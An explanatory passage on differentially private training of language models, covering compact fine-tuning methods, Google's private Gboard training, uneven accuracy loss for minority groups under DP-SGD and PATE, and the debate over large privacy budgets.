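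Training fewer weights also means adding less noise. Kunwar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Enhanced PEFT*, replaced LoRA with a more compact method that trains 7.6 times fewer weights on average, which makes the noise vector about 2.8 times shorter for the same σ. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on the Enron emails and measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses between. At ε = 0.5, perplexity was 27.5 with the compact method and 29.3 with LoRA. Without privacy, LoRA did better, with a perplexity of 17.5 compared with 18.1 for the compact method. A restriction that slightly hurts ordinary training can therefore help private training, but privacy at this level still made both models much worse.

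### Private training on phones

Google uses private training for its phone keyboard, Gboard. The earlier system sent a model to phones that were charging and on Wi-Fi, and each phone computed an update. Which phones took part depended on when they were available, and some contributed often. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement. Phones now upload encrypted training data, and only programs that Google has published in advance can decrypt it. Those programs run inside protected hardware that lets outsiders check which code can use the data. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that such hardware has known security limitations.

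When all the data is ready before training starts, the software can use each phone's data less often and at regular intervals. For an English model trained for 5,000 rounds, this reduced the maximum number of times one phone could take part from eight to three, and the noise multiplier needed for the same guarantee from 9.54 to 5.16.

Google then tested a new English model on 3.5 million devices. People typed about as fast and corrected suggestions about as often as with the existing model. Training took three weeks instead of two months, and the privacy budget was a third as large. That budget is measured in zCDP, which grows with the square of μ, so μ fell by less, from about 1.13 to 0.66. At a 1% false positive rate, the best possible attack would identify 4.8% of participating devices instead of 11.6%.

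The guarantee covers everything a device contributes, so it is stronger than VaultGemma's, which covers a single sequence. But Google has used the new system only for models with up to 10 million weights, a hundredth of VaultGemma's size. Private training is therefore practical for a small model with millions of users, and the resulting model can replace an existing product without making typing noticeably worse.

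### Who loses the most accuracy

Accuracy can fall much more for small groups than it does on average. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 records in a batch come from a minority. With C = 1, their clipped gradients add up to at most 10, while the other 990 can add up to 990. The noise is the same for both, so it can easily obscure what the model would have learned about the minority.

In *DP-SGD vs PATE*, Uniyal, Naidu and colleagues (2021) cite earlier experiments in which DP-SGD reduced accuracy most for groups that already had lower accuracy, and the gap grew as ε fell. They also trained digit classifiers on 500 examples of the digit 8 and 5,000 of each other digit. With DP-SGD, the classifiers were far less accurate on 8s than on other digits, and the gap was widest at the smallest ε. PATE, in which separate models vote, was roughly twice as accurate on 8s at the same ε.

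The definition itself doesn't require such a loss. At ε = 0.5, a group of 500 records can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e²⁵⁰, so a private algorithm can learn a great deal about the group. But for a group of two or three people, a small ε does limit what any private algorithm can learn.

PATE isn't a general solution. It had the advantage of extra public images, and with 250 teachers its accuracy on the 8s fell almost to zero, because each teacher was trained on only about two of them. On photographs of house numbers, with half as many 8s as other digits, both methods classified fewer than 5% of the 8s correctly. These small tests used an artificial minority, so they show that the problem can be severe but not how severe it would be in a modern language model.

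### Is a large ε worth the cost?

Developers who find a small ε impractical often choose a large one and justify it by its effect on real attacks. Grigorenko and colleagues make this argument for ε = 30. McKenna and colleagues say that ε = 1,000 gives no meaningful formal protection against membership inference, but cite experiments in which even larger values stopped attackers from reconstructing records. Ponomareva and colleagues similarly describe language models in which a very large ε still reduced memorization.

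Even with a large ε, the formal guarantee can protect a long random secret, such as an access key that a code-completion model might repeat. At ε = 30, the chance of extracting a random 128-bit key that appears in one record is at most about 3 × 10⁻²⁶ plus δ. But programmers often copy keys between files, and if the key appears in two records, the general formula for groups multiplies δ by about 10¹³ and no longer gives a useful limit on the chance of extraction.

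The case against a large ε is that its practical benefit depends on which attacks people have tried. An AUC of 0.606 is the result of one attack on one model, and Mitchell and colleagues found leakage with new canaries that older ones had missed. Less demanding measures also provide some protection. In Kunwar and colleagues' experiments without noise, the compact method lowered the attack's AUC from 0.95 to 0.89. The attack was still strong, but private training with the same method at ε = 5 lowered its AUC to 0.52, so most of the reduction came from the noise.

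A large ε doesn't remove most of the disadvantage of private pretraining either. McKenna and colleagues found that at ε = 1,000, the best number of training tokens per weight was still closer to the number for ε = 1 than to the number for ordinary training. So even with such a weak guarantee, a developer would have to train a much smaller model than the same amount of computing could otherwise support.
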